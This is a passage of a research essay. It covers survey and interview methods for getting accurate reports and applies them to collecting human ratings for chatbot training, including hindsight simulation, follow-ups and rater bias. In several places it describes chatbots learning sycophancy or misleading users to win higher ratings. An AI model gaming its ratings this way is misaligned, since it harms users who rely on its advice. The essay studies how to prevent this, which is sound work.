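Training can enlarge a small distortion in people's reports, so it makes sense to try to get more accurate reports. Doctors, survey researchers and police officers have methods for this, which suit different problems. A private questionnaire may help someone who is afraid to answer, but it does little for someone who has forgotten the answer or can't accept it.

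Most trials of these methods count how many people admit to something embarrassing or illegal, and treat a higher count as more accurate. Survey researchers call this the "more is better" assumption. It is reasonable if people only hide things, but some exaggerate or misread the question, which can also raise the count. A stronger trial checks the answers against an independent record.

### Answering a computer instead of a person

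The simplest way to reduce fear is to remove the interviewer. In an audio computer-assisted self-interview, a person alone hears recorded questions through headphones while reading them on a screen, then enters the answers.

In *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, Van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues (2009) studied 139 women and 259 men who were joining a long-term HIV study near Mombasa, Kenya. Most were sex workers. Each person answered the same questions twice in one day, once on a computer and once face to face with a counsellor.

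| Reported for the past three months | Computer | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Women who had paid for sex | 49.3% | 5.8% |
| Men who had injected drugs | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Men who had been raped | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Women who had received cash for sex | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Men who had had anal sex | 78.0% | 92.7% |

The behaviours in the last two rows helped people qualify for the study, and the researchers suspect that some recruits exaggerated them to get the health care that came with it. People had a reason to claim these behaviours when talking to a counsellor, and reasons to hide the first three. The computer seems to have weakened both motives. A rise in every row would have been weaker evidence that people answered the computer more honestly.

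It still isn't certain which answers were true. Of the 95 women who used the computer first, 16 denied having received cash for sex, and 15 of those 16 then told the counsellor they had. Those 15 may have exaggerated to the counsellor or misread the screen. The researchers doubted the 49.3% at first, and a woman could easily confuse paying with being paid when nobody is there to explain the question. But 13 women who had reported paying for sex later said in a group discussion that the practice was common. A separate study of male sex workers from the same population found that 68% of their female partners had paid.

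Almost a quarter of the recruits did not complete the computer interview, mostly because they couldn't read. The women among them told the counsellor about more casual partners than the other women did, so the method may miss some of the people at highest risk.

In randomised trials too, people disclose more on a computer than face to face, though the size of the increase varies widely. Adebajo, Obianwu and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of Audio Computer Assisted Self-Interview and Face-To-Face Interview Methods*, studied 712 Nigerian men who have sex with men. Of those who answered on a computer, 16.0% said they had injected drugs in the past year, compared with 0.6% of those interviewed face to face. The men risked prosecution for their sexual behaviour, so privacy could explain much of the difference. But only 4.7% of the computer group reported using cocaine and 2.3% heroin, so some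 may have misunderstood the question about injecting.

In *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics*, Harling, Gumede and colleagues (2017) found a much smaller effect among 340 adults in rural South Africa. On the seven most sensitive questions, an average of 6.1% said yes when they entered their own answers and 4.2% when an interviewer entered them. People entering their own answers also skipped more questions about their sexual behaviour (6.5% against 4.4%), perhaps because only they saw a skip button.

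Biological tests can show whether the extra disclosure is accurate. For example, a test that detects semen can contradict a woman who says she has not had unprotected sex in the past two days. Phoo, Lobo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, reviewed 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, three of which used such tests. Of the five comparisons in those studies, three found no significant difference in accuracy between answers given to computers and to interviewers. In the fourth, the computer answers conflicted with the tests more often, and in the fifth, the face-to-face answers did, though that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

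These tests could detect only recent sex or infection, so they could not verify reports of forced sex, which people made more often on the computer in all eight comparisons in the review. The results show that a higher count of disclosures is not enough to establish accuracy, though they don't show that the extra disclosures were false.

*More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a survey of university graduates that provides somewhat better evidence. Researchers compared the graduates' answers about poor grades with the university's records. Graduates hid poor grades most often from a human interviewer on the telephone. They did so less often when responding to a recorded voice or a website, but many still gave false answers.

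### Randomised response

People who answer questions alone at a computer may still worry about who will read their answers. Warner's randomised response technique, published in 1965, is meant to protect them even if someone reads their answers.

Suppose a clinic wants to know how many of its patients have hidden a symptom from their doctor. Each patient secretly draws a card. Seven cards in ten read "I have hidden a symptom" and the other three read "I have never hidden a symptom". The patient says only "true" or "false" and puts the card back, so nobody else knows which statement the answer refers to.

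Let $p$ be the share of cards with the sensitive statement, $\pi$ the share of patients who have hidden a symptom, and $\lambda$ the share who say "true". If everyone follows the instructions,

$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda}+p-1}{2p-1}$$

where the hats mark estimates from the sample. If 42% of patients say "true", the clinic estimates that $(0.42+0.7-1)/0.4$, or 30%, have hidden something.

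The protection makes the estimate less precise. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, give its variance for $n$ people as

$$\frac{\hat{\pi}(1-\hat{\pi})}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

The first term is the ordinary chance error of a survey, and the second is the error the cards add. With 1,000 patients, the typical error is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if they all answered a direct question honestly. The clinic would need about seven times as many patients to match the direct question's precision.

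The protection is also incomplete. In this example, half of the patients who say "true" have hidden a symptom, compared with 30% of all patients, so an innocent patient who draws the innocent card must give the more suspicious answer. *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth* (Vosgerau and colleagues, 2018) found in nine experiments that people worry about this, and that their worry can push estimates below those from direct questions, or even below zero. If only 5% of patients have hidden a symptom, for example, 32% should say "true". If one in ten of those who should say "true" says "false" to be safe, the share drops to 28.8% and the formula gives an estimate of −3%.

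Early checks of randomised response against records were fairly encouraging. Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues found six studies that asked people about things the researchers already knew they had done, such as being arrested. On average, 38% of answers were false with randomised response, compared with 49% with other methods. But face-to-face interviews averaged 42%, and in two of the six studies randomised response did worse than a face-to-face interview. Computer self-interviews did worst, at 62%, although this came from a single study. Since everyone in these studies had done the thing in question, the studies could not detect false admissions.

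Later tests of randomised response have been less favourable. Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013), in *Asking Sensitive Questions*, interviewed 552 people whom a German court had convicted of minor offences, and found that the technique produced no more admissions than a direct question. *Topic sensitivity still affects honest responding* describes a study in Tanzania in which people used it to answer for fictional characters whose behaviour was printed on a card. These answers could not incriminate them, but the topic's sensitivity still affected how honestly they responded.

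Höglinger and Jann's experiment is the most revealing because it could detect both false denials and false admissions. The researchers had more than 6,000 online workers play one of two dice games for a $2 bonus and later asked them whether they had cheated. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then said whether they had been right. An honest player wins one time in six, so the researchers estimated from the number of claimed wins that about a quarter of the players had cheated.

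Only 10% of the cheaters admitted cheating when asked directly. Two common versions of randomised response did no better, or only slightly better. A newer version, the crosswise model, seemed to work. It pairs the sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the two answers are the same. Almost 30% of cheaters admitted cheating this way, and its overall estimate of about 15% came closest to the truth.

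However, the crosswise model also misclassified 10.7% of the honest players as cheaters. Since three-quarters of players were honest, they contributed about 8 of those 15 percentage points, while real cheaters contributed about 7.5. More than half of the apparent cheaters were therefore honest. Comparing only the totals would have made the crosswise model look like the best method.

Careless answers could produce this result. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) explains that random answers pull the estimate towards 50%, which inflates the figure for any uncommon behaviour. If 22% of honest players had answered at random, about 11% would have been counted as cheaters. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the crosswise model, arguing that random answers don't account for all of its higher estimates.

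Even if everyone follows the instructions, randomised response produces only an estimate for the group. The clinic would learn that about 30% of its patients have hidden a symptom, but not which patients to ask again.

### Questions for people in denial

*Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 121 experiments on stopping people from giving answers meant to make them look good. Many of the methods make an admission safer or less embarrassing, so they should work better for people who are withholding something than for people in denial.

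An open question may help people in denial a little. Someone asked "How has your chest been this week?" can describe a pain without first accepting that it is a heart symptom, whereas saying yes to "Have you had any heart trouble?" means accepting the conclusion they are avoiding. The interviewer can go further with a normalising question, which starts by describing the behaviour as common, as in "Many people wait to see whether chest pain will pass. Have you done that?"

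Zaal and colleagues give an example from a COVID-19 lockdown. One group answered yes or no when asked whether they had recently met friends or gone shopping. A second group first read that some people had changed their behaviour and some had not, and could also answer "occasionally" or "only when necessary". All four of the review's papers on such wording reported that it reduced bias. But they judged this by how many people admitted to the behaviour, without checking the answers against a record of what each person had done. Saying that something is common can also suggest an answer, so a person who is unsure whether they did it may agree that they did.

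Filling in a calendar makes it harder for people to rely on a comforting summary of what happened. In the best-known version, the Timeline Followback, a person marks memorable dates such as birthdays and paydays, then fills in how much they drank each day. The total may surprise someone who thinks of themselves as a light drinker. The user with chest pain could go through the week the same way, noting what they were doing each time the pain began. If it began four times on the stairs and never while lifting, they would find it harder to believe that a strained muscle was the cause.

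In a 2012 meta-analysis by Hjorthøj and colleagues, calendar reports of drug use agreed with biological tests about 87% of the time for cannabis and 79% for cocaine. This suggests that calendars can be fairly accurate, but a simple question might have agreed with the tests just as often.

Beauclair, Meng and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating audio computer assisted self-interviews in urban south African communities*, combined a private computer interview with an on-screen timeline of each person's relationships. Men in Cape Town were 3.4 times as likely as women to report more than two partners in the past year, compared with 10.6 to 22 times as likely in face-to-face surveys in three nearby countries. Beauclair and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign of greater honesty, because they assume that men usually exaggerate and women understate. But if privacy had stopped men exaggerating,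 a smaller share of men should have reported more than two partners than in the other surveys, and the share was far larger (35.8% against 2.0% to 7.4%). The results may differ simply because the study covered poorer urban communities in Cape Town, while the other surveys covered whole countries.

Detailed calendars also give people a reason to leave things out. Some of the South Africans Harling and colleagues interviewed realised that each partner they reported would bring more questions, and were relieved to have few to report. A 63-year-old man said he couldn't count his lifetime partners because he had never known he would need to remember them.

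The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing in the 1980s for people with drinking problems, and later refined it with Stephen Rollnick. The interviewer asks open questions, repeats back what the person seems to mean, and invites them to give their own reasons for and against changing. The interviewer avoids arguing, because a person who has to defend their drinking may talk themselves into continuing. With the driver who fears losing their licence, an interviewer might ask what worries them about seeing a doctor and what worries them about not seeing one.

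Lundahl and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 119 studies found that motivational interviewing had a small beneficial effect on behaviour, about 0.22 standard deviations. This isn't evidence that the method makes people's reports more accurate. An interviewer who responds warmly whenever someone admits to a problem may encourage them to overstate it. A clinician who needs an accurate report of someone's drinking should probably get it before starting motivational interviewing.

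### Checking with relatives and laboratories

Another person's account can reveal what someone in denial leaves out. For example, a partner may have noticed that the user now stops halfway up the stairs. Relatives can be wrong too, so a disagreement doesn't prove denial, but it is a reason to ask both people for details, such as when the user last climbed the stairs without stopping.

Laboratory tests don't depend on what anyone is willing to believe, and they are the strongest check when a suitable one exists, although most cover a narrow question and a short period. A test can show that a report is wrong but not why. Van der Elst and colleagues mention a woman who denied having anal sex but had inflammation of the rectum, and could not fully explain the mismatch. She might have been hiding something or misunderstood the question, or the inflammation might have had another cause.

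People may also answer differently if they expect their answers to be checked. In the "bogus pipeline" procedure, researchers attach sensors to participants and falsely tell them that the sensors can detect lies. Only one of the three papers on this procedure in Zaal and colleagues' review found that it reduced bias. The deception raises ethical problems, and the procedure gives people no reason to change a false answer they sincerely believe.

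### The cognitive interview

For honest people who can't remember well, the best-tested method is the cognitive interview, which the psychologists Ronald Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed for police witnesses in the 1980s. (Survey researchers use the same name for something else, asking people how they understood a draft question.) A full interview goes roughly as follows:

1. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and explains that the witness, who was there, should do most of the talking and should say "I don't know" instead of guessing.
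2. The witness mentally returns to the scene, picturing where they stood, what they could hear and how they felt.
3. The witness describes everything they remember, however trivial, and the interviewer doesn't interrupt.
4. The interviewer asks open questions about things the witness has already mentioned, and only then narrower ones.
5. The witness may go through the events again in reverse order, or describe what they could have seen from another position.
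6. The interviewer goes over the account with the witness, who can correct it or add to it.

Returning to the scene helps because people often remember more about an event when they think about its surroundings. Telling the story backwards makes it harder to fill gaps with what usually happens. The third and fourth steps also reduce the interviewer's influence, because an interviewer who mostly listens has fewer chances to suggest an answer.

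Two meta-analyses have found that the cognitive interview greatly increases the number of correct details people recall. Köhnken and colleagues (1999) combined 55 comparisons with other interviews and found increases of 0.87 standard deviations in correct details and 0.28 in errors. Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) found increases of 1.20 in correct details and 0.24 in errors, with no significant increase in invented details.

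The account as a whole can be just as reliable despite the extra errors. In the earlier meta-analysis, about 85% of the details from cognitive interviews were correct, compared with 82% from the other interviews. If an ordinary interview produced 41 correct details and 9 errors, a cognitive interview might produce 55 and 10. Detectives looking for leads would gladly accept one more error to get 14 more correct details, but less so if the error concerned an important detail, such as the colour of the getaway car.

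Most of these experiments used witnesses to films or staged events, who had nothing to hide. The method also takes longer than an ordinary interview and requires training. Rapport might even do harm when the subject is embarrassing. Zaal and colleagues describe a study of interviews about depression and anxiety in which people who got on well with their interviewer gave more socially desirable answers. The study measured rapport but did not manipulate it, so these people may have got on well with their interviewer because they avoided the hard subjects.

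Several of these steps could help the user with chest pain. Asking them to picture the first time it hurt might help them remember the stairs, or an earlier episode they had not connected with this one. But if picturing the moment frightens them again, they could find it harder to recall the rest of the week.

### Line-ups and confidence statements

Careful questioning is of limited use if the questioner knows which answer they want. An officer who knows which person in a line-up is the suspect may lean forward when the witness looks at that person, or suggest another look when the witness chooses someone else. The officer may do this without intending to, and the witness may not notice.

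In a blind line-up, the officer in charge doesn't know who the suspect is. A small police force that can't spare such an officer can get much the same protection by putting each photograph in an identical folder and shuffling the folders, so that the officer in charge can't see which photograph the witness is looking at. In either case, the officer should tell the witness that the culprit may not be there.

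Greathouse and Kovera (2009) had people play officers and witnesses to test how an officer's knowledge of who the suspect is affects witnesses' choices. When the instructions and layout of the line-up encouraged guessing, witnesses were more likely to choose the suspect if the officer knew who it was, even when the suspect was innocent. The officer's knowledge seemed to lead witnesses who would have chosen someone else in the line-up to choose the suspect instead, which would make weak witnesses look like good ones. Using an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is removes this influence, but it can't improve a poor memory or fix a line-up in which only the suspect fits the description.

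The officer should also record how sure the witness is, in the witness's own words, immediately after the choice and before any feedback can inflate their confidence. A blind officer can better take this statement because they don't know whether the witness chose the suspect, so their reaction can't reveal it.

The table summarises the evidence that each method improves accuracy, as distinct from increasing disclosure.

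| Method | Distortion it addresses | Evidence that it improves accuracy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer self-interview | Fear of the interviewer's reaction | Mixed: disclosure often rises, but biological checks mostly show no difference | People can misread questions, and some can't use it |
| Randomised response | Fear of being identified | Weak: early checks were favourable, later ones mostly were not | Gives only group estimates, and people break the rules |
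| Open and normalising questions | Embarrassment, and perhaps mild denial | Weak for normalising wording: more people admit things, but the trials did not check the answers | Normalising wording can suggest an answer |
| Calendar of daily behaviour | Comfortable summaries and poor recall | Moderate: reports agree fairly well with drug tests, but the gain over simple questions is unclear | Takes effort, which may lead people to report less |
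| Motivational interviewing | Resistance to an unwelcome conclusion | Little: the trials mainly measured changes in behaviour | The interviewer steers the conversation |
| Relative's account | Denial and withholding | Moderate for visible behaviour, weak for feelings | Relatives have partial knowledge and their own biases |
| Laboratory test | Denial and withholding | Strong where a suitable test exists | Covers few questions and can't explain a mismatch |
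| Cognitive interview | Incomplete recall and leading questions | Strong for correct details, with a small increase in errors | Needs time, training and a willing witness |
| Blind line-up | The officer's influence on a choice | Good in experiments, especially when witnesses might guess | Can't correct a poor memory or an unfair line-up |
| Immediate confidence statement | Later inflation of confidence | Strong for preserving the original judgement | Doesn't improve the choice itself |

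## Better ways to collect ratings for training

Doctors and police officers mostly want people to report what happened to them. AI developers also need people to judge answers, and can change when they ask, whom they ask and how they word the question.

### Judging advice by its results

A user who gives a comforting answer a thumbs up is predicting that its advice will turn out well, and the answer itself has influenced that prediction. A chatbot trained on such ratings can raise its score by making people too optimistic. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose having a language model simulate the consequences of the advice and showing them to people before they rate it.

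They tested it mainly in an imaginary shop. Each customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask. Collecting a label takes three steps:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A "world model", the language model that simulates consequences, reports whether the purchase met the requirement.
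3. A judge who knows how the purchases turned out compares two such visits and picks the better service.

The chatbot then trains on these labels in the usual way. For the training data, a language model also played the customer and the judge. To check the model's judgments against people's, Liang and colleagues had 30 participants judge each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. Ten scenarios aren't many, though. If the model's true rate of agreement with the majority were 75%, it would match all ten about 6% of the time.

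In the main human study, 200 participants shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate or hindsight ratings. They rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and could return it. Afterward, all participants rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
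| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with 1 for the lowest price. Immediate ratings were almost the same for a chatbot that misled people and one that served them much better. However, participants were shopping to meet a requirement they had been assigned, and the chatbot's replies were written in advance.

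### When the simulation is wrong

In the shop, a table of features shows whether a television has 8K resolution, but a simulator has no such table for chest pain and must guess whether the user has heart disease. Liang and colleagues argue that the method can tolerate errors because the world model can predict the outcome without seeing the conversation, so the chatbot's claims can't make the prediction more optimistic. In a test with simulated customers, replacing the world model with a much smaller one lowered the average value of decisions only from 0.18 to 0.12, compared with −0.71 for training on immediate ratings.

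This is reassuring if the simulator is merely less accurate, but much less reassuring if it errs in a consistent direction. For example, if the simulator nearly always shows chest pain disappearing with rest, judges will favour the comforting answer, and the chatbot will learn to give it.

Even an accurate simulator could mislead judges about rare disasters. Suppose one in ten users who send this message has heart disease, and a judge sees one simulated future per label. In nine futures out of ten, the muscle heals and the comforting answer spares the user a worrying trip to the doctor. In the tenth, the user has a heart attack. A preference label records which answer the judge preferred but not how much better it was, so the comforting answer gets 90% of the labels, which gives it a reward advantage of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points. Showing judges what happens to a hundred such users at once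 might avoid this.

A simulation can also stop too soon to show harm. Untreated heart disease, for example, may take months to cause any. If each day counts $\gamma$ times as much as the day before, Liang and colleagues' bound implies that stopping after $N$ days can leave out up to a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of what matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is up to 92% for a one-week simulation and 3% for a one-year simulation.

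### Asking users again later

Developers would not need a simulator if they collected real outcomes. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking willing users follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate models, and train on the answers only after validating them. The training would apply to an optional mode for personal advice.

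*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health and relationships. According to Anderson and colleagues, the participants' well-being did not improve.

Published examples of training a chatbot on people's real later outcomes are hard to find. As a cheaper substitute, Anderson and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, then using its predictions as the reward. Developers would still need real outcomes to train the predictive model.

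Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that follow-ups can be sparse, biased and a risk to privacy. If a developer contacts 10,000 users with chest pain and 5% reply, it gets 500 replies. If one in ten of those who reply has heart disease, only about 50 replies come from the people for whom the blunt answer mattered most, and none come from users who died.

Asking for a thumbs up or down later could also penalize good advice. A user who saw a doctor and turned out to have a strained muscle might mark the blunt answer down as alarmist. It would be better to ask users whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found. Users who still believe a false reassurance can answer the first question accurately.

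### The prompt's author as judge

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that chatbots become more sycophantic when people rate the answers to their own prompts. Whether this is right depends on how many other raters share the prompt writer's mistake.

Let $s$ be the share of raters who hold the user's false belief. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer with probability $a$, and other raters prefer it with probability $b$. Overall, the agreeing answer wins with probability

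$$P = sa + (1-s)b$$

If $a$ is 70% and $b$ is 40%, prompt authors choose the agreeing answer 70% of the time. If 20% of strangers share the author's mistake, strangers choose that answer 46% of the time, so most of their ratings favor the correction. If 80% share the mistake, the figure is 64%, and using strangers hardly helps. Many people would probably blame a muscle for chest pain after a weekend of lifting boxes, so strangers may be little better than the user in this case.

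To test the conjecture, researchers could find factual questions that people get wrong and have those people write prompts stating their beliefs. For each prompt, they would prepare an agreeing answer and a correcting one, matched for length and warmth, and show both to the prompt's writer, to strangers who hold the same belief and to strangers who don't. If writers and like-minded strangers prefer the agreeing answer equally often, shared belief explains the bias. If writers prefer it more often, having written the prompt must matter too, perhaps because of pride or fear. Training a separate reward model for each group, with the same number of labels, would then show whether the difference carries over to new prompts.

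Independent raters don't know facts such as a father's early heart attack, but developers could ask users for them and, with permission, pass them on. Raters would still lack anything the user hid or denied, though a medically trained rater might notice that something important is missing. The user is still the best judge of whether the answer felt kind and made sense to them.

### Teaching raters and rewording the question

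Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether developers can change how people judge. Participants compared two short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple grid game. The vehicle earned points for collecting coins and reaching a goal, and lost one point for each move. People can compare such paths by the total points each one collected or by regret, which is the number of points lost by not making the best possible moves.

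The researchers illustrate the difference with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. Similarly, a reassuring guess about chest pain can be bad advice even if it turns out to be right.

In three sets of experiments, they tried to move people towards one way of judging or the other:

| Change | People per group | Did choices move in the intended direction? |
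|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's points or regret | 39–43 | Yes, for both |
| Teaching people to calculate points or regret | 10 | Yes, for both |
| Teaching them in one game, then testing them in another | 10 | Yes for points, no for regret |
| Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" (points) | 9 | Yes, slightly |
| Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" (regret) | 9 | Not significantly |

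The numbers on the screen changed participants' choices even though nobody told them to use the numbers, so developers should be careful about what they put next to an answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out, and those participants reported more trouble focusing. In a version of the game with random jumps, one reworded question significantly moved people towards a way of judging that the researchers had not intended.

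The changes usually helped an algorithm learn a better reward from people's choices, but teaching people to add up points made the learned reward worse. These experiments measured whether people followed a rule, and following a rule is useful only if the rule is right. For example, a developer could train raters to reward reassurance and get very consistent labels that favour bad advice.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 161 people whose jobs involve giving advice, such as teachers and counsellors, rank replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. Raters ranked the replies first by overall effectiveness, then by how much they would help someone who followed them for several months. Replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 ranked about equally on the first question. GPT-4o's ranked higher on the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Asking about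 the long term is easy, but there is little evidence so far that it changes which model raters prefer.

### Separate scores for comfort and accuracy

Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. A rater who always rewards support will look consistent, so asking the same question again won't reveal the problem. Asking raters to score informativeness and emotional support separately makes it clearer what each score means.

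Kumar and colleagues asked raters separate questions about whether each reply was supportive, likely to be effective, and more focused on pleasing the person than on giving objective guidance. Raters scored GPT-4o slightly higher than GPT-5 on almost every quality, but also considered it slightly more focused on pleasing the person. The overall ranking put the two models about level and didn't show these differences.

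A rater who thinks advice will be effective may be wrong. For the chest-pain answers, someone qualified would have to identify the false medical statements. The study also didn't train a model on the separate scores, so it can't show that training on them leads to better answers.

### What raters believe the AI can do

A rater who thinks a chatbot is an excellent diagnostician may prefer a confident reassurance, while one who remembers that it can't listen to the user's heart may prefer an answer that sends the user to a doctor. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether beliefs about an AI's abilities affect raters' labels. Before comparing fast driving with more cautious driving, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and some watched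 neither.

Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks, and the final analysis used 46 in each group. Those who saw the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be the more cautious 31 percentage points more often than the other. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

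The researchers checked participants' written comments and found that the crash had lowered their opinion of the car. But a crash video may also frighten people, and frightened people might prefer cautious driving whatever they think of the car. The study can't fully separate the two explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues argue that raters should have an accurate idea of what the AI will be able to do after training. In a simulated grid with dangerous cliffs, an agent that never slipped scored 7.92 with labels based on the expectation of perfect control, and 3.47 with labels based on the expectation that it would move at random half the time. An agent that did move at random half the time scored higher with labels based on that expectation (−7.36 against −8.45). Accurate expectations usually led to higher scores, though not in every comparison.

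They advise telling raters about the AI's limitations and regularly showing them how the current version behaves. The examples need to be representative. A developer who showed raters only the chatbot's worst medical mistakes would push them towards caution rather than inform them.

### Order, fatigue and breaks

There is less evidence about the rating session itself. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on image generation, describes a common precaution. Raters compared 200 pairs of images in random order, with each model's image randomly placed on the left or right, and could take breaks when they liked. With random placement, a habit of clicking on the left adds noise to the ratings but doesn't favor either model. It doesn't help if tired raters start choosing whichever answer is shorter or friendlier. The researchers didn't compare these precautions with any alternative.

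Abdulmumin and colleagues found that runs of identical labels grew longer over time. A developer could treat this as a sign that a rater needs a break, although the researchers did not test whether a break would help.

The rating format may matter too. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) compared a simple choice between two answers, a five-point scale and a new format that lets raters express hesitation. The paper's measure of quality fell by 0.08 an hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the scale and 0.03 with the new format. But each group had only five raters, so one unusually careful person could account for much of the difference.

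Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building checks into data collection by repeating some items in a later session, rewording others and randomising the order. They also cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed people's answers. Raters who have no real preference between two responses may need a similar option.

### A protocol for the frightened user's question

A user with chest pain may need help urgently, so the assistant should answer before anyone asks for feedback. If the user agrees to share the conversation, the steps below would follow, though no one has tested them together.

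| Step | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The user describes when the pain occurred and any relevant history | Tested only elsewhere | Calendar reports of drug use agree fairly well with laboratory tests |
| The user scores how kind and how clear the answer was, but not its medical accuracy | Tested on AI feedback | People can score support and usefulness separately, but the effect on training is unknown |
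| Medically trained strangers who have the user's facts judge the advice | Untested | Shapira and colleagues offer only a conjecture about independent raters |
| Raters first see typical examples of what the chatbot gets right and wrong | Tested only elsewhere | One video changed preferences about driving slightly |
| Raters see what would probably happen to 100 such users after each answer | Untested | Single simulated outcomes worked for shopping advice |
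| Raters say which answer is better advice given what the user knew, or that they can't tell | Tested only elsewhere | Similar wording had no significant effect in a grid game |
| Raters record their choice and confidence before hearing anyone else's view | Tested only elsewhere | Later feedback inflates eyewitnesses' confidence |
| Raters see some pairs again on another day, with the answers in a different order | Tested on AI feedback | Repeated items reveal inconsistent raters, but may not improve the model |
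| Raters work in short sessions with breaks and a limited number of distressing prompts | Untested | Mortágua tested fatigue-aware scheduling only on simulated annotators |
| Two weeks later, the user says whether they saw a doctor and what the doctor found | Untested | Anderson and colleagues propose follow-ups but have not trained a model on them |

The medical raters' judgement should come first. The user's scores for kindness and clarity would only break ties between answers the raters consider equally sound, such as a curt instruction to see a doctor and a gentler one. This would let the chatbot learn to comfort people without misleading them.

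All this costs far more than a thumbs up, so a developer might use it only for questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous. To find out whether it is worth the money, the developer could collect ordinary labels for the same prompts, train a second chatbot on them, and ask doctors to compare the two chatbots' answers without knowing which is which.

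## Correcting distorted labels after they are collected

Collecting labels carefully is expensive, and a developer may already own millions of ordinary ones. Correcting those would be cheaper, but the developer can't tell from the labels alone how much correction they need.

### What the labels can't reveal

Suppose 60% of people prefer the comforting answer about chest pain. The gap in its favour on the Bradley-Terry scale is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. If fear biases everyone's judgement by the same amount, this gap is the sum of that bias and the gap there would be without it. Many pairs of numbers add up to 0.405, so the 60% figure alone is not enough to work out how much of the gap is due to fear.

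| Preference without bias | Shared bias | How often a chatbot trained on the unbiased preference would comfort |
|---|---|---|
| 0.405 (for comfort) | 0 | 98% |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.405 | 50% |
| −0.405 (for bluntness) | 0.81 | 2% |

The last column assumes that the starting model gives both answers equally often and that $\lambda = 0.1$. Each row requires a completely different chatbot, but the predicted figure is 60% in all three, so more labels would make the 60% more certain without showing which row is correct.

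Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a combination of what the person wants and a "planner", the process, flaws included, that turns wants into actions. For any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. In one of their examples, Alice holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and be judging her chances by the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and be judging her chances by how confident he looks.

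Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior isn't enough to work out what they want. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always does the wrong thing, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. A realistic account of human error would be much longer than either, because it would have to explain details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

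People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share "normative assumptions" about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they did not get from observation alone. An algorithm that infers what people want from their behaviour also needs such assumptions.

Modest assumptions may be enough to separate what people want from the errors they make. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, a 2022 paper, argues that if you know both what people do and how they err, you can deduce what they want. In the chest-pain case, if an independent measurement put the bias at 0.2, the remaining preference for comfort would be 0.205. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried two ways of making up for not knowing how people err. One assumes that people are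 close to rational. The other starts with tasks where the researcher already knows what the person wants, learns their typical errors there, and applies that knowledge to other tasks.

They tested both on simulated agents that moved around a grid and had faults such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. Learning an agent's faults could work better than assuming the wrong fault. However, the neural network used to learn them modelled planning inexactly, which reduced accuracy by more than the learning improved it. The solution can therefore still be poor even when outside information makes the problem solvable in principle.

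### Comparing raters with one another

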